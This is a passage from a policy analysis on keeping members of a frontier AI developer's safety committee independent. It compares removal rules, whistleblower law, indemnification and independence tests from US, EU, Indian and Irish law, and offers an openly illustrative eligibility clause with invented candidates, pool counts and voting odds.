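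Even if committee members are private citizens, a president could put political pressure on them through a regulator that approves them, because the president can now dismiss most regulators who refuse to withdraw an approval. The FTC's power to enforce the Facebook order creates the same risk. A statute should therefore limit the regulator to checking stated facts, such as shareholdings and past jobs, and let the member challenge a withdrawal in court.

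In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court left in place an order that kept Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in office while she fought her removal. In the opinion, quoted by Ballotpedia, the Court warned that the opposite result would turn for-cause protection into "little more than at-will employment". According to the National Constitution Center, the central issue was that the president had not let Cook answer the accusations before trying to remove her. A safety statute should require notice and a hearing, and should keep the member in the seat until a court has ruled, because winning a lawsuit two years after a model's release would achieve very little.

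### Whether whistleblower law covers a member

California's SB 53 bans retaliation against certain people who report dangers at an AI developer, but it doesn't protect outside members of a safety committee, including directors who aren't employees. The law protects a "covered employee", whom the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. California's general whistleblower law likewise protects employees.

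If the developer hid the 4 dangerous answers out of 200, a tester on its staff could report that to the state's attorney general with legal protection. A committee member who reported the same thing would have no protection, because an independent member does not work for the developer.

SB 53 protects reports to government authorities, to a person with authority over the employee, and to another covered employee who can investigate. An outside committee member may be none of these, so a tester who took results straight to the committee, without using the developer's formal reporting channel, might lack protection. A statute should name the committee as a protected recipient.

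The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 is much broader. Article 4 covers shareholders, self-employed people and members of a company's management or supervisory bodies, "including non-executive members". The directive bans retaliation, including dismissal, early termination of a contract and damage to a person's reputation. If a person suffers harm after reporting a breach, the company must prove that it acted for other reasons. Article 87 of the AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of that act.

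The directive still protects reports of unlawful conduct but not votes, so it wouldn't cover a member who votes against a release that is legal but unwise. It is also unclear how far the directive would help a member in San Francisco who sits on an American company's committee. Anti-retaliation law can therefore supplement a rule on removal but can't replace it. A statute should cover votes, questions and requests for information as well as reports, and protect members for some years after they leave.

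### Legal costs and silence

A developer can frighten members without dismissing them. If it sued a member for leaking test results, the member's defense could easily cost $2 million, or almost seven years of a $300,000 annual fee. Shareholders might also sue members over the cost of a delay.

Companies usually promise to cover such costs, which lawyers call indemnification. Section 145 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a company indemnify directors, officers, employees and agents who acted in good faith, and pay their legal bills as they arise. The company must reimburse directors and officers who win their cases. Much of this is optional, and the promise matters most when the dispute is with the company itself. A member of a separate committee who isn't a director should check whether the company's promise covers them.

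A safety statute could require the developer to advance members' legal costs within 30 days, including in disputes with the developer, and to buy insurance that covers members for six years after they leave. Members who acted dishonestly would have to repay the money. Members should also be immune from damages for good-faith votes, since few people would accept a part-time post that put their house at risk.

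A developer can also use money to keep former members silent. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, threatening to take away equity they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the threat, and OpenAI released former employees from the terms. Committee members with no equity can't be threatened in this way, but a developer could make their final payment or continued legal cover depend on a similar promise.

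The law should void non-disparagement clauses for committee members but leave ordinary confidentiality in place. A former member should be free to tell a regulator everything and to tell the public that the developer ignored the committee, but not to make public the details of how a model helped someone make a virus.

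## Putting the tests into one clause and applying it to candidates

A candidate can pass a test on past jobs but fail one on shares, so a drafter has to decide how to combine the tests. India combines many of them in a single statutory definition for company directors, and the United States does the same for people who oversee investment funds.

### India's independent directors

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires at least a third of a listed company's directors to be independent. Section 149(6), in the Income Tax Department's *Company to have Board of Directors* (2013), excludes anyone who represents an investor, a lender or a government on the board. It also excludes the company's promoters (roughly, its founders and controllers) and their relatives, people who worked for the company in the past three financial years, and anyone who, together with relatives, holds at least 2% of the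 votes. An independent director's other dealings with the company may not exceed 10% of the director's total income.

The act also covers charities, for which the American exchanges have looser rules. A person who runs a nonprofit does not count as independent if it gets 25% or more of its receipts from the company, its promoters or its directors. The head of a charity funded mainly by the chief executive's personal donations would therefore fail in India but could pass the New York Stock Exchange's bright-line tests.

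Independent directors may not receive stock options. After two consecutive terms of up to five years each, they must leave the board for three years and may not work with the company in any other capacity during that time. The American exchange rules have no such cooling-off period.

Some of the act's limits are too loose for a safety committee. At a $1.5 trillion developer, a holding just under the 2% limit could be worth almost $30 billion. The act also allows profit-based commission. According to Conventus Law, India's securities regulator has its own test for listed companies, which covers only "material" financial ties but goes back three years instead of two. A safety statute should say whether its definition replaces other definitions or adds to them.

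### "Interested persons" in American fund law

An American mutual fund usually pays an outside adviser to choose its investments, and the fund's directors watch the adviser on behalf of its investors. The Investment Company Act of 1940 therefore defines who is an "interested person" of the adviser. The definition includes anyone who knowingly has a direct or indirect beneficial interest, however small, in the adviser's securities. But owning shares in the fund does not by itself make a director an interested person of the fund.

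That distinction suits a safety committee. Fund directors may gain or lose money alongside the investors they protect, but they may not have a stake in the firm they monitor. A safety committee protects the public and monitors the developer, so its members should have no stake in the developer.

The act uses different look-back periods for different ties. A lawyer counts as interested if they have acted for the adviser since the start of the fund's last two completed financial years, but a broker or lender counts only for certain dealings in the past six months. The SEC applies the catch-all standard, and can issue an order naming someone as interested because of a material business or professional relationship with the adviser or its chief executive. The order takes effect after at least 60 days and is never retroactive, so directors can rely on the bright-line tests until then.

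### An illustrative clause

The clause below is illustrative and does not come from any existing law. The "regulator's list" is the list, suggested earlier, of large developers and their main investors and suppliers.

> 1. A person may not serve on a developer's safety committee if the person
>
>    (a) works for the developer or has done so in the past three years;
>
>    (b) owns shares, options or profit rights in a company on the regulator's list, except through a diversified fund;
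>
>    (c) receives money or free services from the developer, apart from the committee fee and offers open to everyone on published terms;
>
>    (d) works for or is a director of:
>
>       (i) a rival developer;
>
>       (ii) an organization that owns at least 1% of the developer or has at least 5% of its own investments in the developer; or
>
>       (iii) a business whose yearly dealings with the developer exceed $100 million or 5% of the business's revenue; or
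>
>    (e) leads an organization or research team that gets at least 25% of its income from an owner described in (d)(ii).
>
> 2. The holdings and income of everyone in the person's household count as the person's own. So does any support the developer gives to a research team the person leads. The job of a parent, child, brother or sister counts if that relative is an executive of the developer or can influence its model tests.
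>
> 3. The regulator must refuse anyone whom a reasonable member of the public, knowing all the facts, would not trust to judge a release impartially. General opinions about AI are not a reason to refuse.
>
> 4. A member with a lesser tie to a matter must disclose the tie and take no part in that matter. Lesser ties include having built the test or safeguard under review, and a close friendship with the person responsible for it.
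>
> 5. Paragraph 1(d) does not exclude the directors of a nonprofit that controls the developer.

Separate clauses would cover terms, removal, waivers and later jobs.

### Four candidates

The table applies the illustrative clause and five existing sets of rules to four invented candidates. For the auditor rule, it treats each candidate and their employer as if they were the audit firm. "Passes" under the exchange rules means no bright-line test excludes the candidate, though the board must still make its own finding of independence.

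| Rules | Researcher who left the developer four years ago and holds $20 million in vested shares | Professor whose laboratory gets $400,000 a year in compute credits from the developer | Head of a customer that buys $300 million a year | Head of a nonprofit with 60% of its budget from a foundation that owns the developer's stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | Passes | Passes | Fails if the customer's revenue is below $15 billion | Passes |
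| Nasdaq | Passes | Passes | Passes if the developer is large | Passes |
| SEC auditor rule | Fails until they sell | Probably fails | Probably fails | Depends on the foundation's influence |
| EU panel | Officials decide | Officials decide | Probably fails | Officials decide |
| Public criteria for Anthropic's trustees | Fails until they sell | Unclear | Unclear | Probably fails |
| Illustrative clause | Fails until they sell | Depends on the terms of the credits | Fails | Depends on the foundation's holdings |

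A listed company's board could accept the researcher, since the New York Stock Exchange's *Independence Tests* don't bar shareholders. EU officials would see the old job and the shares on the declaration form and would have to weigh them. Selling the shares would solve most of the problem. The SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* lets a new auditor sell its shares before signing the engagement letter or starting work, whichever comes first. A sale would also satisfy the public criteria for Anthropic's trustees, though the trust agreement, still unpublished in October, may be stricter.

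The professor is harder to judge. Credits of $400,000 hardly matter to a university with a $3 billion budget, but they may keep the laboratory running, and a listed company's board would have to decide which matters more. The auditor rule's exemption for ordinary consumers might cover credits that every laboratory can get, but probably not a special deal. In the EU, the contract may be between the developer and the university, so officials would have to decide whether it affects the professor's independence. The ban on equity and profit sharing that Anthropic described in July would allow the credits, but the broader phrase it used in January, "no financial stake", might not.

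Purchases of $300 million disqualify the customer's chief executive under the NYSE test if the customer's revenue is below $15 billion, and under the Nasdaq test if the developer's revenue is below $6 billion. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Mowshowitz, which is above the Nasdaq threshold. But Nasdaq also tests each of the past three years against that year's revenue. If the customer already spent $300 million when the developer's revenue was $5 billion, its chief executive would fail for three more years, even though the customer had become less important to the developer.

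The auditor rule's exemption for consumers might cover a company that buys a chatbot for its staff, but probably not one that builds its main product on the developer's models. Such a company probably also counts as a provider under the EU's AI Act, because it offers an AI system under its own name. Its chief executive would then normally be an employee of a provider, which the panel's rules forbid if the job could affect independence. Anthropic's criteria don't mention customers. They require only independence from management and investors, and it is unclear whether a person who negotiates prices with management every year meets that requirement.

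The nonprofit's head passes the exchange tests because the money comes from the foundation, not the developer. India's 25% test would also miss this tie unless the foundation was itself a promoter or a related company. The auditor rule's ban on doing business with influential owners probably covers a foundation with 20% of the shares, but not one with 0.1%. It is also debatable whether a grant is a business relationship, though a reasonable investor might object to it anyway. Under Anthropic's wording, someone who relies on a shareholder for 60% of their budget is hard to describe as independent of investors. The illustrative clause is more definite, and the candidate fails it if the foundation has $300 million of its $4 billion in the developer, because that is 7.5% of its investments.

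### Who decides and what members declare

A regulator, not the developer's board, should apply the clause, but a slow regulator could leave a committee short of members for months. Under the Investment Company Act, if someone asks the SEC to rule on whether one person controls a company and the SEC doesn't answer within 60 days, the request is treated as granted until it decides. A safety statute could similarly let a candidate who passes the bright-line tests serve after 30 days while the regulator finishes considering the catch-all standard.

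Indian independent directors declare that they meet the criteria at their first board meeting, at the first meeting of every financial year, and whenever their circumstances change. Safety committee members could follow the same schedule and also confirm before each release vote that nothing has changed. If members only filled in a yearly form, a spouse's new job at the developer could go unreported until the next form was due.

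The regulator should publish the declarations, as the EU does for its panel, but leave out home addresses and the exact value of unrelated investments. It should also publish its reasons for accepting a doubtful tie. In the US, the SEC's Rule 10A-3 on audit committees, published in the eCFR, similarly requires a company that relies on certain exemptions from the independence rules to disclose this and assess whether doing so would materially harm the committee's ability to act independently. A developer would seldom admit such harm, so the regulator should write the assessment.

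### Time to correct a lapse, and penalties

Members can lose their independence by accident, for example if they inherit shares or their employer signs a large contract with the developer. The auditor rule's 30-day limit for selling inherited shares is a reasonable model. The year that an audit committee member may get is too long for a committee that reviews frequent releases. Until the member corrects the lapse, they should not vote and a substitute should take their place.

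Rule 10A-3 requires a listed company to notify its exchange promptly after one of its executives learns of a material breach. A safety statute should also place this duty on the member, who will usually know first.

The final penalty under Rule 10A-3 is delisting, which would hurt shareholders so much that an exchange will hesitate to use it, so smaller penalties are more believable. A member who lied on a declaration could lose the seat, repay the fees and stay off all such committees for five years. A developer that knew about the lie could pay a fine and have to wait for a new vote before releasing anything else. Under the European Commission's regulation, failing to declare an interest is itself a ground for dismissal from the panel.

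Honest mistakes call for more leniency. Indian law holds independent directors liable for a company's wrongdoing only if they knew of it through the board's work and agreed to it, or failed to act diligently. A similar standard would excuse a member whose spouse, when asked, forgot about $500 of stock, but not a member who never asked.

### Whether past decisions stand

Suppose the committee approves a release by three votes to two. A month later, a journalist discovers that one of the three owned $2 million of the developer's shares. By then, millions of people may be using the model.

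Company law has long kept decisions like this in force. The Irish Statute Book's *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845* made directors' acts valid even if someone later discovered that a director was disqualified. Ireland still has the rule in section 135 of the Law Reform Commission's *Companies Act 2014*. It protects people who dealt with the company in good faith and had no way to check its directors.

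India has the same rule, except that under section 176 of its Companies Act, *Defects in appointment of directors not to invalidate actions taken* (2013), nothing a director does is valid once the company has noticed that the appointment was invalid or had ended.

The traditional rule suits a safety committee less well, because a bad decision could injure people who never dealt with the developer. But canceling every vote in which a disqualified member took part would let a developer overturn a six-week delay it disliked by finding a small mistake in a member's finances.

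A fairer rule would keep the original decision in force for up to 14 days while the other members and a substitute vote again. If the disqualified member's vote could not have changed the result, no new vote would be needed. The regulator could suspend the model in the meantime if the danger seemed serious. If the developer had known about the shares, its approval should lapse at once, as under the Indian exception, because it could otherwise gain a month of sales by keeping quiet.

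### How each bar shrinks the pool

Nobody has counted the people who can judge a frontier model's test results and are willing to serve on a committee, so the figures below are invented. They start from 200 such people and show how the bars interact. The last row is a condition of service rather than part of the clause.

| Bar or condition | People who fail it | Of those, not already excluded | People left |
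|---|---|---|---|
| Works for any large developer, or left this one within three years | 90 | 90 | 110 |
| Owns barred shares and refuses to sell | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| Receives money or special credits from the developer | 40 | 18 | 72 |
| Works for a large investor or business partner | 25 | 12 | 60 |
| Leads a team or organization that depends on a large investor | 15 | 10 | 50 |
| Won't agree to wait a year before joining the developer | 60 | 12 | 38 |

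Although 70 people fail the ban on shares, it rules out only 20 extra candidates here, because most people who own developers' shares also work for developers. Removing a rule can also restore fewer candidates than it seems to. If the legislature removed the rule on teams that depend on an investor, it would recover at most ten people, and fewer if some of them refused the one-year wait.

With 38 people left, one developer could easily fill a committee of five. But five developers, each with five members and two substitutes, would need 35 people if nobody served twice. The pools would differ a little, because someone who left one developer last year could serve at another, but nearly every eligible person would still have to say yes.

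The real pool of candidates may be larger. The European Commission recruited 60 independent experts for its panel, but its rules don't automatically exclude shareholders or recent employees, and many of the 60 have skills other than testing models. A drafter who can't find enough candidates should make the restrictions easier to meet, for instance by deferring tax on share sales, before removing any.

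### Every member or only a majority

Another way to keep experts eligible is to require only some members to pass the tests. The Investment Company Act lets interested persons fill up to 60% of a fund's board, though it sets a stricter requirement for some dealings. Under the U.S. Code's *Affiliations or interest of directors, officers, and employees*, a fund may not employ a director as its regular broker unless a majority of the board are neither such brokers nor affiliated with one. American exchanges also generally require only a majority of the board to be independent, but they require it of every member of the audit committee.

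On a small committee, the difference can change the outcome. Suppose the test results are worrying enough that each independent member has a 70% chance of voting for a delay, whatever the others do. Members who are not independent always vote for release, and a simple majority of the five members decides.

| Committee of five | Chance of a delay |
|---|---|
| Five independent members | 84% |
| Four independent members | 65% |
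| Three independent members | 34% |
| Three independent members, and a release also needs a majority of them | 78% |

If only three of the five members are independent, all three must agree to stop a release, because the other two give the developer two of the three votes it needs. A committee with an independent majority can therefore be much weaker than it sounds. It is probably less weak than this vote count suggests, since members persuade each other and people with ties to a company sometimes vote against its leaders, as Adam D'Angelo did at OpenAI.

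Counting the independent members' votes separately recovers most of the loss and requires only three people who pass the independence tests. But the other two members would still see every paper and join every discussion, and they might be the only ones who understood the test. Rule 10A-3 has a stricter arrangement for some foreign companies, under which an affiliate's representative may attend the audit committee as an observer but may not vote or act as chair.

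The safest default for a safety committee is to require every voting member to pass the independence tests. If the regulator grants a waiver to one expert on a committee of five, a release should also need votes from three of the four independent members. The expert could argue and vote for a release but never cast the deciding vote for it.
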